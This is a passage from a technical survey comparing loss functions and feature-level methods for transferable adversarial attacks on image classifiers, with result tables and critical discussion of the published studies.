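| Temperature 10 | 89.0% | 87.8% | 81.0% | 79.2% | 62.5% |
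| Adaptive margin | 87.4% | 81.7% | 61.3% | 51.6% | 23.0% |
| Angle | 92.4% | 89.1% | 80.3% | 79.2% | 66.3% |

The adaptive margin does better than the logit loss when the target is the runner-up class, but less than half as well when the target is the last-ranked class. Its formula may explain why. Until the target has the highest logit, the top two logits belong to other classes, and the gap between them doesn't measure how far the target has to go. If that gap is small, dividing by it enlarges the logits and concentrates the downward push on the leading class. An unlikely target takes longer to get past this stage.

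The size of the drop is also open to doubt. For the same pair of networks, the adaptive margin scored 76.5% on the dataset's assigned targets but 51.6% on targets ranked 500th. Plain cross-entropy shows a similar mismatch, as noted earlier. Scores for the logit loss, the angle loss and a temperature of 5 differ by two points or less between the two experiments. Something in the ranked experiment seems to have lowered the scores of only the adaptive margin and cross-entropy, and the 23.0% may partly reflect that.

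Of the two constant temperatures, 5 works better than 10 when the target is the runner-up class, and 10 works better from the 200th rank down. This fits the idea that temperature controls how strongly the loss pushes down competing classes. Pushing down the top class is useful when the target is already second, because the target mainly has to displace that class, while a target near the bottom mainly needs its own logit raised.

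Two smaller tests also limit the claim that calibration is better. Against ResNet-50s with altered training or an added image-cleaning step, the angle loss succeeded less often than the logit loss in all four cases (for example, 31.0% against 37.9% on a network trained with the augmentation method AugMix). When Weng and colleagues submitted 100 images made on four surrogates to Google Cloud Vision, the logit loss produced the target label for 16 of them, a temperature of 5 for 15 and the adaptive margin for 12.

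### Scaling by the spread of the logits

The same group developed a further version because their method required choosing a calibration for each surrogate. *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* starts from the distribution of logits on 1,000 images. The gap between the highest logit and the mean varied widely between images on the same network, and the standard deviation of the logits varied between networks.

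The obvious normalisation subtracts the mean from each logit and divides by the standard deviation σ. Softmax ignores a constant shift, so this is simply a temperature proportional to σ. It beat the logit loss but was mostly behind the earlier calibrations. The paper attributes this to σ growing along with the target's logit, which flattens the probabilities too much. The final version divides every logit by

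$$C = \frac{z_{(1)} - \mu}{k\,\sigma} ,$$

where μ is the mean logit and k is a constant, set to 2. The paper calls k a temperature, but it works in reverse: a larger k makes the divisor smaller and the probabilities sharper.

Unlike the adaptive margin, the formula does not remove differences of scale between networks. If all the logits of one network are twice those of another, $z_{(1)} - \mu$ and σ both double, so C stays the same and the calibrated logits are still twice as large.

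The improvements are correspondingly modest. These are averages over 16 target models, most of them CNNs and one of them usually the surrogate itself:

| Surrogate | Logit | Temperature 5 | Temperature 10 | Adaptive margin | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 34.8% | 37.3% | 37.1% | 37.1% | 37.8% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 55.7% | 58.8% | 57.6% | 58.5% | 60.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | 24.2% | 25.5% | 25.7% | 25.4% | 26.1% |
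| Inception-v3 | 9.2% | 9.3% | 9.3% | 9.5% | 9.4% |

Adversarial training adds perturbed images to the training data. Elsewhere the paper gives the same attack from DenseNet-121 an average of 25.3%, which would put it behind both constant temperatures. VGG-16, the surrogate on which the earlier calibrations disagreed most, is not among the four. The method also still needs tuning. When it was combined with truncated feature mixing, the paper's other proposal, k = 5 gave better results than k = 2 against CNNs when the surrogate was ResNet-50, but worse results when it was DenseNet-121.

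### The true class's logit

In *On Single-Model Transferable Targeted Attacks*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2023) looked for flaws in three objectives: cross-entropy, the Poincaré and triplet loss, and the logit loss. Like Weng and colleagues, they propose transforming the logits before computing the loss. Their transformation is meant to counter both the fading gradient of cross-entropy and the growing gradient of the Poincaré loss.

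Sun and colleagues object that the logit loss does nothing to hold down the logit of the image's original class, which may rise during the attack along with the target's. Their balanced logit loss takes both logits into account. This correction is narrower than temperature, which pushes down every non-target logit to some degree. It also differs from the targeted Carlini-Wagner loss, which pushes down whichever non-target logit is currently highest. They report improvements on ImageNet and two datasets of small images, including for low-ranked targets and against defences.

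### Tests on transformers

All the target models in Weng and colleagues' main comparisons are CNNs. Their one transformer test was from ViT to DeiT, which has the same design but is trained with a recipe that needs less data. After 20 steps, cross-entropy and the logit loss each succeeded on 1.1% of images, the adaptive margin on 1.5% and a temperature of 5 on 1.7%. The best and worst differ by six images in a thousand. Weng and colleagues stopped at 20 steps because longer runs overfitted the surrogate, so the test doesn't include the long attacks in which the losses separate on CNNs. The abstract of Sun and colleagues' paper doesn't mention transformers.

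The normalised calibration has had a wider test, against five transformers. The paper reports them individually only for attacks that also use truncated feature mixing, but it gives that attack with both the logit loss and the normalised loss, which isolates the effect of the loss:

| Target model | ResNet-50, logit | ResNet-50, normalised | Adversarially trained ResNet-50, logit | Adversarially trained ResNet-50, normalised |
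|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 4.4% | 4.5% | 30.0% | 32.6% |
| ConViT | 8.8% | 11.1% | 45.4% | 47.5% |
| Twins | 25.1% | 26.9% | 54.1% | 59.4% |
| PiT | 27.6% | 30.6% | 63.4% | 68.1% |
| LeViT | 47.0% | 52.4% | 70.8% | 76.7% |

With the ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the new loss raises success by 5.4 points on LeViT, a hybrid with convolutional early layers, and by 0.1 points, or one image, on ViT. Switching to the adversarially trained ResNet-50 raises success on ViT by about 26 to 28 points with either loss.

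Wang and colleagues independently tested Weng and colleagues' method with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Their benchmark reports one set of results for it, under the name Logit Margin, and these show no clear advantage over the logit loss on either transformers or CNNs. Logit Margin reaches 1.6% against 2.4% for the logit loss on ViT, 8.8% against 10.5% on Swin, 6.0% against 5.5% on PiT, 24.3% against 24.7% on Visformer and 21.9% against 22.8% on VGG-16, a CNN.

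In the benchmark, however, attacks with either loss fooled their own surrogate, ResNet-50, only about 57% of the time, which is less often than usual. Wang and colleagues recommend newer ResNet weights, trained with stronger data augmentation. If they used those weights here, the logits may have had a different scale, and a temperature chosen for the older network would no longer be right.

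## Margin and relative losses in untargeted attacks

In untargeted attacks, Weng and colleagues gained only about two points from widening the margin. These attacks have no chosen class to raise, so the loss determines which other classes rise as the true class falls. *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2022) compared three losses: cross-entropy, the Carlini-Wagner (CW) loss and a new loss called relative cross-entropy.

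### Where each loss pushes the image

Their worked example has three classes, A (the true class), B and C, with logits of 1, 0.2 and −1.2. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.64, 0.29 and 0.07. The attack raises the loss, so it pushes a logit up when the gradient of the loss with respect to that logit is positive.

| Loss | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| CW | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Cross-entropy | −0.36 | +0.29 | +0.07 |
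| Relative cross-entropy | −0.67 | +0.33 | +0.33 |
| Cross-entropy aimed at the least likely class | −0.64 | −0.29 | +0.93 |

The CW loss raises only the logit of B, the highest-scoring wrong class. Cross-entropy raises B's logit about four times as strongly as C's, and the relative loss raises both equally.

Because these logits sum to zero, Zhang and colleagues picture the attack as movement on a plane. The CW direction is perpendicular to the boundary between A and B, so it is the shortest way across. The relative direction points straight away from A. An attacker who could move the logits directly would reach the boundary after a distance of 0.57 in the CW direction and 0.65 in the relative direction. Making A the lowest of the three logits would take a distance of 3.11 in the CW direction but 1.80 in the relative direction.

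Real attackers can change only pixels, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, so the actual path will differ. But their experiments are consistent with this account. The relative loss was behind cross-entropy in the first few steps, then pushed the true class much further down than cross-entropy did.

### Relative cross-entropy as a logit loss

The relative loss takes the cross-entropy for the true class y and subtracts the average cross-entropy over all K classes:

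$$L_{rel} = L_{CE}(y) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} L_{CE}(k), \qquad L_{CE}(k) = -z_k + \log \sum_j e^{z_j} .$$

The logarithm is the same for every class, so it cancels:

$$L_{rel} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k z_k - z_y .$$

This loss simplifies to the mean logit minus the true class's logit, with no softmax. On ImageNet, it gives the true class a weight of −0.999 and every other class a weight of +0.001 throughout the attack.

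The mean logit also hardly changes. On five ImageNet networks, Zhang and colleagues found that an image's 1,000 logits summed to between 0.00 and 0.08 on average, although their absolute values summed to about 1,830 on ResNet-50. The sum stayed near zero for perturbed images too. Maximising the relative loss therefore amounts to lowering the true class's logit, so the relative loss is the untargeted counterpart of the logit loss. The near-zero sums also support Weng and colleagues' assumption that the class weight vectors nearly cancel.

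The *relativistic* cross-entropy in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2019) is a different loss from the relative loss, despite the similar name and shared abbreviation, RCE. It subtracts the clean image's logits from the perturbed image's logits and applies ordinary cross-entropy to the differences. When the perturbation is zero, all the differences are zero, so softmax gives every class a probability of 1/K and the gradient on the logits is the same as for the relative loss. Once the logits change, the gradients differ because the relativistic loss gives more weight to the wrong classes whose logits have risen most.

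Naseer and colleagues used their loss to train a perturbation generator, with ResNet-152 as the surrogate and paintings as the training images. The loss raised the fooling rate on DenseNet-121 from 66.5% to 75.2%, and by seven to eight points on three other CNNs. They attribute the gains to the loss's larger gradients, but larger gradients alone would not change an update that uses only the gradient's sign.

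### The CW loss as a low-temperature limit

Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner introduced the margin between logits, now called the CW loss, as an attack objective in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). They wanted the smallest perturbation that would make a network they had full access to predict a chosen class. Cross-entropy always succeeded but needed larger perturbations than the margin did. They attributed this to its gradient, which varied so much in size during the search that no fixed weight could balance the loss against the penalty on the perturbation. This reason for preferring the CW loss does not apply to I-FGSM, which has no such penalty and discards the gradient's size.

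The two losses are closely related all the same. As in the targeted case, the temperature T determines how cross-entropy divides its push among the other classes. Here the push is upward, and any two wrong classes, i and j, receive it in the ratio

$$\frac{q_i}{q_j} = e^{(z_i - z_j)/T} .$$

In the three-class example, B leads C by 1.4. The ratio is about 4 at a temperature of 1, 16 at 0.5 and more than a million at 0.1. As T approaches zero, B takes the whole push and the weights, apart from a common factor, become −1, +1 and 0, which are those of the CW loss. (At the other extreme, the ratio approaches 1 and cross-entropy turns into the relative loss.)

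### Similar success, different ranks

Zhang and colleagues used the same 1,000 competition images as Zhao and colleagues, with a limit of 16/255 and 20 steps of 4/255. Besides the success rate they recorded the *interest class rank*, which in an untargeted attack is the position of the true class when the target model's logits are sorted from highest to lowest. A rank of 1 means that the attack failed, and 1,000 is the furthest the true class can fall. These are the results for plain I-FGSM from ResNet-50, with the average rank after each success rate:

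| Target model | CW | Cross-entropy | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 76.5%, rank 15 | 75.4%, rank 34 | 75.8%, rank 72 |
| VGG-16 | 74.3%, rank 19 | 76.4%, rank 41 | 78.5%, rank 81 |
| ResNet-152 | 85.6%, rank 24 | 85.2%, rank 61 | 85.6%, rank 145 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 75.2%, rank 23 | 77.3%, rank 39 | 79.8%, rank 70 |
| Inception-v3 | 34.6%, rank 5 | 34.8%, rank 8 | 36.8%, rank 13 |

On DenseNet-121, the best and worst losses differ in success by only 11 images in a thousand, but the true class falls almost five times as far in the ranking under the relative loss as under the CW loss. Adding momentum, input transformations and gradient smoothing raised success on this model to between 98.1% and 99.3%, with average ranks for the true class of 78, 221 and 483. When DenseNet-121 is the surrogate, the relative loss no longer has its small lead in success. In the plain attack, it succeeded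 on fewer images than cross-entropy against four of five target models, though it still pushed the true class further down the ranking on all five.

Attacks with all three losses fooled ResNet-50 itself every time. On that model, the true class had an average rank of 391 with CW, 753 with cross-entropy and 1,000 with the relative loss, so the relative loss put the true class last on essentially every image. Targeting the least likely class with cross-entropy gave an average rank of only 491.

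Changing the temperature moved cross-entropy between these extremes, from a rank of 394 at a temperature of 1/4 to 947 at 2 and almost 1,000 at 8. At 1/100 the rank dropped to 77. Zhang and colleagues say this agrees with the CW loss, which they list at 56, but elsewhere they report about 390 for the same loss. Rounding may explain the 77. At that temperature, 32-bit arithmetic gives a gradient of exactly zero whenever the true class leads by more than about one logit, so the attack never starts.

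These success rates are much higher than the 36.5% that Wang and colleagues found for plain I-FGSM against VGG-16, probably in large part because the steps were larger. Zhang and colleagues found that transfer improved with larger steps, with more steps of a fixed size, and with the overall (Euclidean) size of the perturbation. That favours the simpler explanation of why plain I-FGSM transfers badly, which is that its perturbations are too small. But size cannot be the whole explanation, because with enough large steps I-FGSM overtook the single-step attack, which already moves almost every colour value to the limit.

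### When the rank matters

If only the top label counts, an attack that moves the true class to rank 2 is as successful as one that moves it to rank 500. The rank matters when a system shows or uses several candidate labels. If it uses the top five, for example, an attack succeeds only if the true class falls to sixth place or lower. The rank can also help distinguish between attacks whose top-1 success rates are all near 99%.

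Zhang and colleagues call the true class's rank equivalent to success at every cutoff. This is true for a single image, but an average rank of 72 could come from a few images where the true class fell very far. Their separate curves for each cutoff are better evidence, and the relative loss also does best on these, most clearly at the stricter cutoffs.

Attacks that pushed the true class further down the ranking could also tolerate more damage to the perturbation. With Gaussian noise added, the true class's average rank on ResNet-50 was 33 for CW, 71 for cross-entropy and 201 for the relative loss. Zhang and colleagues did not report how many of these images still fooled the network.

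### Other untargeted tests

*Fuzziness-tuned* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared the losses under a tighter perturbation limit of 8/255, averaging success over five CNN target models. Across three surrogates and two stronger versions of I-FGSM, the relative loss beat cross-entropy in two of six cases and trailed it in the other four by up to four points. Cross-entropy with a tuned temperature and a multiplier on the true class's logit beat both losses in all six cases. However, Yang and colleagues chose the temperature and multiplier using success rates on the target models, which biases the comparison in their method's favor.

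The CW loss has a much clearer advantage in some attacks that query the target model directly. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) tested Square Attack, a random search guided by the model's scores, on ResNet-50 with a budget of 15,000 iterations. The attack succeeded on 85.0% of images with cross-entropy and 98.7% with the CW loss. The CW loss uses the highest-scoring wrong class at each step, and fixing cross-entropy on one wrong class partway through the search raised its success rate to 98.0%. Such a search can stop as soon as it crosses the target model's boundary. A transfer attack crosses the surrogate's boundary early but must still cross the target's, so finding the quickest way across the surrogate's boundary helps less.

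### Why the loss matters more in targeted attacks

Zhang and colleagues also ran targeted attacks from ResNet-50, with 200 steps, momentum, input transformations and gradient smoothing. Here a lower rank is better, because it is the target class's rank.

| Target model | Cross-entropy | Poincaré and triplet | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 38.2%, rank 22 | 55.3%, rank 14 | 70.2%, rank 5 |
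| VGG-16 | 26.5%, rank 46 | 37.2%, rank 40 | 59.8%, rank 8 |
| Inception-v3 | 3.4%, rank 246 | 6.7%, rank 215 | 9.3%, rank 157 |

The relative loss performs much as the algebra predicts. Its success rates are within three percentage points of those Zhao and colleagues' logit loss reached on the same architectures after 300 steps.

An untargeted attack is easier than a targeted one because it succeeds when any of the 999 wrong classes outscores the true class. Once that happens, lowering the true class's score further doesn't increase the success rate. A targeted attack succeeds only when the target class outscores all 999 others on the target model. With cross-entropy, the target class often scores near the top but not first, so a loss that raises its score further turns more failures into successes.

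In an untargeted attack, the cross-entropy gradient also scales with $1-p_y$, which is small at the start and approaches 1 as the attack succeeds. In a targeted attack, the gradient fades only later, once the network is confident in the target. Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, point out that early in a targeted attack, cross-entropy lowers the original class's score while raising the target's, which is faster than raising the target's alone.

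Targeted results with DenseNet-121 as the surrogate suggest that this fading weakens the attack. Against ResNet-50, cross-entropy succeeded on 15.7% of images, the CW loss on 38.3% and the relative loss on 45.5%. The CW loss succeeded more than twice as often as cross-entropy, but it should have done worse if cross-entropy's only fault were concentrating the downward push on the leading rivals.

Weng and colleagues' temperature results for the same pair agree with this. Lowering the temperature of cross-entropy from 1 to 0.5 cut the success rate by about two-thirds. In exact arithmetic, the CW loss is the limit of cross-entropy as the temperature approaches zero, yet it did far better than cross-entropy at either temperature. Class weights therefore cannot explain the whole advantage of the logit loss, although they may explain why the CW loss does worse than the relative loss. Rounding,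 or the way momentum handles small gradients, may account for much of the rest, but neither group isolated these effects.

### Results on ViT and MLP-Mixer

The supplement to Zhang and colleagues' paper has one test on networks that are not CNNs. It uses targeted attacks, with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 as the surrogate and two sizes each of ViT and MLP-Mixer as the targets. Like ViT, MLP-Mixer cuts the image into patches, but it mixes them with fully connected layers instead of attention.

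| Target model | Plain, cross-entropy | Plain, relative | With additions, cross-entropy | With additions, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 3% | 28% | 42% | 49% |
| ViT-Large | 7% | 25% | 41% | 54% |
| MLP-Mixer-Base | 9% | 31% | 38% | 44% |
| MLP-Mixer-Large | 6% | 17% | 13% | 28% |

The relative loss leads throughout, but on ViT-Base its lead shrinks from 25 points to 7 once the attack includes momentum, input transformations and gradient smoothing. Every rate is a whole percentage, which suggests about 100 test images, so the 7-point lead may be only seven images. As in the normalised-calibration experiments, much of the success on ViT probably comes from the surrogate's adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues don't report the same test with an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate, or any untargeted results on these models.

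## Disrupting intermediate features to cause any error

Changing the loss on the class scores usually changes untargeted success by only a few percentage points, but computing the loss on a hidden layer instead can have a much larger effect. In *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021) attacked Inception-v4 with images crafted on Inception-v3, using ten steps with momentum and the usual perturbation limit of 16/255. They succeeded on 41.6% of images with cross-entropy and on 83.5% with a loss on hidden features.

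They attribute this to networks sharing many features but using them differently. The early layers detect basic patterns that carry little information about the object in the image, and the last layers adapt to how one network separates the classes. The middle layers already represent objects but depend less on the architecture.

Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019) give another reason in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*. The limit ε caps the change in each pixel but does not fix the size of the resulting change in a hidden layer, so an attacker can enlarge the disturbance there without making the change to the image more visible. *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack* (2020) reports that larger disturbances in the middle layers generally go with higher transfer.

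### From distance to direction

Gu and colleagues credit Zhou and others with showing in 2018 that pushing hidden features away from those of the clean image improves transfer. That attack keeps the usual classification loss and adds the squared distance between the clean and perturbed feature maps, summed over several layers. Another term smooths the perturbation by discouraging differences between neighbouring pixels. A simpler attack called NRDM maximises only the distance at one layer k,

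$$\|f_k(x') - f_k(x)\|_2 ,$$

where $f_k(x)$ is the list of activations at that layer.

Distance is a crude objective because it treats all changes of the same size alike, so strengthening a feature that supports the true class counts as much as weakening it. The squared distance also has zero gradient when x′ equals x, because it is at its minimum there, so the attack has to start from a small random perturbation or take its initial direction from another loss.

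Huang and colleagues borrow the direction from an ordinary attack. Their Intermediate Level Attack (ILA) first makes an adversarial image $x^a$ by some standard method, then starts again from the clean image and maximises

$$\big(f_k(x') - f_k(x)\big) \cdot \big(f_k(x^a) - f_k(x)\big) .$$

This dot product grows as the features move further in the direction that $x^a$ moved them, and sideways movement adds nothing.

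Huang and colleagues tested ILA on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with ResNet-18 as the surrogate. After 20 steps of I-FGSM, DenseNet-121 still classified 45.8% of the images correctly. Using ten steps of I-FGSM to set the direction, followed by ten steps of ILA, reduced that to 27.7%. On GoogLeNet, another CNN, accuracy fell from 58.6% to 35.8%. The attack lost some white-box strength, with ResNet-18's own accuracy rising from 3.3% to 7.6%. ILA also improved on Zhou's attack, which Huang and colleagues had to reimplement. On ImageNet, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, ILA cut Inception-v4's accuracy from 21.5% to 16.3%.

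The choice of layer matters a good deal, and Huang and colleagues found a way to make it using only the surrogate. They ran ILA on each candidate layer, then measured the disturbance at every layer and divided it by the disturbance $x^a$ caused there. The latest candidate that still produced a peak in this ratio was the best choice or close to it. In ResNet-18, that was the third of four stages, which worked best against all three target models.

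They attribute the optimal depth to two opposing effects. The borrowed direction improves with depth. In later layers, it formed a smaller angle with the direction of a perturbation that fooled four networks at once. Near the output, however, the surrogate's decision boundary becomes almost linear in its features, while other networks' boundaries may not be, so following the surrogate's boundary closely becomes a disadvantage. To test this explanation, they added three layers to the end of ResNet-18. Performance at late layers fell less when nonlinear activations followed the added layers than when the added layers were purely linear.

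Even when an attack has a good direction for changing the features, the feature changes produced by real pixel changes drift away from it. In *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) argue that this drift weakens two-stage attacks such as ILA. Their method, ILPD, seeks the direction and size of the feature change together.

### The Feature Importance-aware Attack

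Wang, Guo and colleagues get their direction from the clean image, without a preliminary attack. Their Feature Importance-aware Attack (FIA) asks how much each hidden feature contributes to the true class's logit $z_y$. The gradient of $z_y$ with respect to the feature is an obvious measure, but they found it visually noisy, with large values well away from the object. They therefore average it over N randomly masked copies of the image:

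$$\Delta = \frac{1}{C} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\partial z_y(x \odot M_n)}{\partial f_k(x \odot M_n)} , \qquad L_{FIA} = \sum_j \Delta_j \, f_{k,j}(x') .$$

Each mask $M_n$ blacks out a random 30% of the pixels, N is 30, and C scales the result to length one. Masking destroys fine detail but leaves the object's overall shape, so gradients that depend on the detail should vary from copy to copy and largely cancel. The attacker computes Δ once, keeps it fixed, and minimises the loss with momentum I-FGSM, which lowers features with positive weights and raises those with negative weights.

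Take a layer with three features and only three masked copies:

| Feature | Clean value | Gradient on each copy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.9, 0.8, 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.5, −1.2, −0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.4, −0.5, −0.6 | −0.5 |

Without C, the loss on the clean image is 0.9 × 2.0 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.55. If the attack lowers feature 1 to 1.2 and raises feature 3 to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.63. Feature 2 has no effect, although it would have had the largest weight on the first copy alone. Under the distance objective, raising feature 1 to 2.8 would score the same as lowering it to 1.2.

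FIA's loss, like ILA's, is a dot product between the features and a fixed vector, with −Δ in place of ILA's borrowed direction. It is also related to the logit losses of the previous section. In a network whose last layer is linear, the gradient of $z_y$ with respect to the final features is the weight vector $W_y$, whatever the mask. Applied to those features, FIA would lower the true class's logit, which is almost what the relative loss does. The masks make a difference only at earlier layers.

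These are some of the results with Inception-v3 as the surrogate:

| Attack | Inception-v4 | ResNet-152 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 41.6% | 29.7% | 38.6% |
| Cross-entropy with resizing and patch-wise noise | 70.5% | 56.3% | 57.7% |
| Feature distance (NRDM) | 60.3% | 31.8% | 38.5% |
| FIA | 83.5% | 64.9% | 71.4% |
| FIA with resizing and patch-wise noise | 87.8% | 74.4% | 82.4% |

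Pure distance is no better than cross-entropy on VGG-16, so attacking a hidden layer is not enough by itself.

Wang, Guo and colleagues report average gains of 9.5 points on ordinary models and 12.8 points on defended (adversarially trained) ones. FIA alone leads the best competing attack for each pair of models by an average of about 6 points on ordinary models and 5 on defended ones, where it loses 7 of 20 comparisons. The 12.8 figure matches the lead when the better of FIA and FIA combined with other techniques is counted in each case. Many of the rival attacks were themselves combinations, which made them strong competition. FIA gains about 25 points on ordinary models over cross-entropy and momentum alone.

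### Ablations and the choice of layer

To isolate the effect of averaging, Wang, Guo and colleagues compared a loss based on feature distance, a loss weighted by the clean image's gradient, and a loss weighted by the averaged gradient. The loss weighted by the averaged gradient performed much better than the other two in every case.

Averaging gradients also helps attacks on the class scores, so the comparison does not show how much of FIA's overall gain requires a hidden layer. For attacks transferred from ResNet-50 to Swin in Wang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark, using gradients from nearby images to correct each cross-entropy gradient raised the success rate from 28.1% to 53.5%.

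Using more masked copies improved the attack, but the gains were diminishing by about 30 copies. Masking 20% to 30% of the pixels worked best against ordinary models and about 10% against defended ones, while masking half the pixels destroyed too much of the image. Success also depended heavily on the layer, and middle layers worked best in Inception-v3 and VGG-16. In ResNet-152, the attack used the end of the second of four blocks, which is earlier than the layer Huang and colleagues chose in ResNet-18.

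Wang, Guo and colleagues picked a few middle layers, then chose one "according to the empirical results", apparently meaning its success on the target models. An attacker without access to those models could not choose a layer this way or know which masking rate to use. Huang and colleagues' method avoids the layer-selection problem, but none of the papers covered here tests it with FIA.

### Different copies of the image

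Later attacks mostly keep FIA's weighted sum and change the image copies used to compute the weights. All are meant to separate features that other networks share from features specific to the surrogate.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks*, object that gradients can saturate. An important feature can have a gradient near zero because the output has stopped responding to small changes in it. Their attack, NAA, averages gradients over copies of the image that brighten in equal steps from black to normal. It then multiplies this average by the difference between a feature's activation on the image and on a black image to estimate how much the feature contributes to the output. An exact calculation would need a separate gradient for every feature. NAA avoids this by assuming that the gradients before and after the chosen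 layer vary independently as the image brightens.

NAA minimises the total contribution and can weight positive and negative contributions differently. If the weights are equal and the contributions are not transformed further, the activations on the black image only add a constant to the objective, and NAA is the same as FIA except that it uses darkened copies of the image instead of masked ones.

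With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, Zhang, Wu and colleagues report an improvement over FIA from 71.6% to 77.1% on a ResNet and from 36.1% to 50.5% on a defended Inception-v3. The second comparison may be unfair to FIA. Wang, Guo and colleagues had reported 43.9% for the same attack with 10% masking, so the 36.1% probably comes from the setting for ordinary models. Luo, Ge and Wang (2025), in *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability*, reran both attacks on defended models with 10% masking and found a smaller gap, with FIA at 43.3% and the newer attack at 49.9%. FIA was slightly ahead on ordinary Inception-v4 and VGG-16.

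The random patch attack (RPA) masks square patches of several sizes instead of single pixels. Luo and colleagues' attack, SAFER, first divides each copy of the image into a grid of 5 × 5 blocks and replaces about a tenth of them with blocks from images of other classes. It then converts the result into spatial frequencies, which range from low for gradual changes across the image to high for edges and texture. Finally, it adds a weaker, rotated copy of this spectrum to the original spectrum and converts the sum back into an image.

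### SAFER on transformers

Luo and colleagues tested these attacks on five transformers, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. CaiT and DeiT are variants of ViT.

| Target model | Cross-entropy | FIA | RPA | NAA | SAFER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT | 13.0% | 34.6% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 43.8% |
| CaiT | 13.9% | 37.8% | 41.0% | 42.1% | 46.0% |
| PiT | 17.0% | 37.4% | 40.0% | 44.2% | 46.8% |
| Swin | 20.4% | 50.9% | 54.0% | 54.3% | 59.0% |
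| Visformer | 20.1% | 50.4% | 52.2% | 53.6% | 59.5% |

FIA's average success rate is about 25 percentage points higher than cross-entropy's, and SAFER's is another 9 points higher. So weights computed on a CNN's features carry over to transformers, which process images very differently. The same SAFER images still fooled CNNs more often, with success rates of 87.2% on Inception-v4 and 78.2% on VGG-16.

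Both parts of SAFER contribute. Against VGG-16, the success rate was 61.6% with only the block replacement, 70.9% with only the frequency change and 77.5% with both. Luo and colleagues say that CNNs rely heavily on high frequencies, and that altering these frequencies in the copies helps the attack find and disrupt texture features. But by FIA's reasoning, averaging over altered copies favours features that survive the alteration, so scrambling fine texture would shift the weights towards features that don't depend on it. The success rates are consistent with either explanation, and Luo and colleagues do not measure which features receive the most weight.

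### Repeated steps in feature space

These attacks keep their weights fixed, so they push the features in the same direction at every step. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pixel2Feature Attack (P2FA)* that many steps in pixel space therefore achieve about as much as a single step in feature space. Changing the features may also change which ones matter most to the classification, but these attacks don't update the weights to match.

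P2FA changes the features directly several times, guided by feature importance. It then searches for an image that produces the altered features. This search is needed because an arbitrary set of activations may not correspond to any image within the pixel limit.

### A strong attack without a feature loss

*Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) compares seven earlier attacks using ResNet-50 as the surrogate. P2FA was the strongest of them, with an average success rate of 83.4%. The paper's own attack, LTA, uses plain cross-entropy on the surrogate's output and averaged 89.9%.

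LTA changes how the attacker edits the image. It uses the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose encoder compresses an image into a small grid of numbers, the latent code, and whose decoder turns the code back into an image. LTA encodes the clean image and adjusts the code for 150 steps to raise the surrogate's cross-entropy on the decoded image. At each step it averages the loss over four random resizings and crops, and every ten steps it smooths the change to the code. The latent code belongs to the image generator, so adjusting it is different from optimizing an objective on the classifier's hidden features.

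Both averages include ResNet-50 itself, which both attacks fool every time. Leaving it out shows a much more uneven result:

| Attack from ResNet-50 | Four other CNNs, average | ViT | PiT | Visformer | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILPD | 81.9% | 46.1% | 61.7% | 69.7% | 66.5% |
| BFA, another feature attack | 91.6% | 49.5% | 72.1% | 86.1% | 83.4% |
| P2FA | 94.5% | 39.4% | 65.5% | 85.1% | 82.5% |
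| LTA | 90.9% | 71.3% | 91.1% | 92.1% | 91.4% |

P2FA is better on the CNNs, and LTA's higher average comes entirely from the transformers. The difference is largest on ViT and much smaller on Visformer and Swin, whose designs are closer to a CNN's.

The attacks had unequal budgets, though. LTA only penalises pixel changes above 16/255 and does not clip them. Its images have an average peak signal-to-noise ratio of 22.26 dB, where a lower value means a larger change. An image that keeps every colour value within 16/255 cannot fall below 24.05 dB, so at least some of LTA's images break the limit. P2FA averages 26.92 dB, which corresponds to roughly a third of LTA's squared error. The penalty also seems to have little influence, since setting its threshold anywhere from 4/255 to 32/255 changed LTA's average success by less than half a point.

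Some of LTA's extra distortion comes from encoding and decoding the image, which without any attack already gives 25.98 dB and an average error rate of only 10.2%. The larger changes were no more obvious to people. In a small test, eight participants took LTA's images for originals 19.0% of the time, P2FA's 11.5% of the time and clean images 91.5% of the time.

Perturbation size alone would not explain the pattern in the table, because if LTA succeeded only by changing the image more, it should also have beaten P2FA on the CNNs. Shaar and colleagues attribute its success on transformers to the decoder, which tends to produce smooth changes instead of pixel-level texture. They measured the frequencies in 100 perturbations and found that LTA's were far more concentrated at low frequencies. This is consistent with their explanation, but they did not test low-frequency perturbations made without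 the decoder.

The random resizing and cropping also raised average success, from 82.0% to 90.3% in versions with smoothing but no pixel penalty. The lower figure is just below P2FA's average, despite the larger distortion. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, LTA reached 98.4% success, against 79.3% for the best earlier attack, but its distortion was also very large. The average of 18.75 dB corresponds to more than three times the maximum squared error under a strict 16/255 limit.

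### Whether shared features cause the transfer

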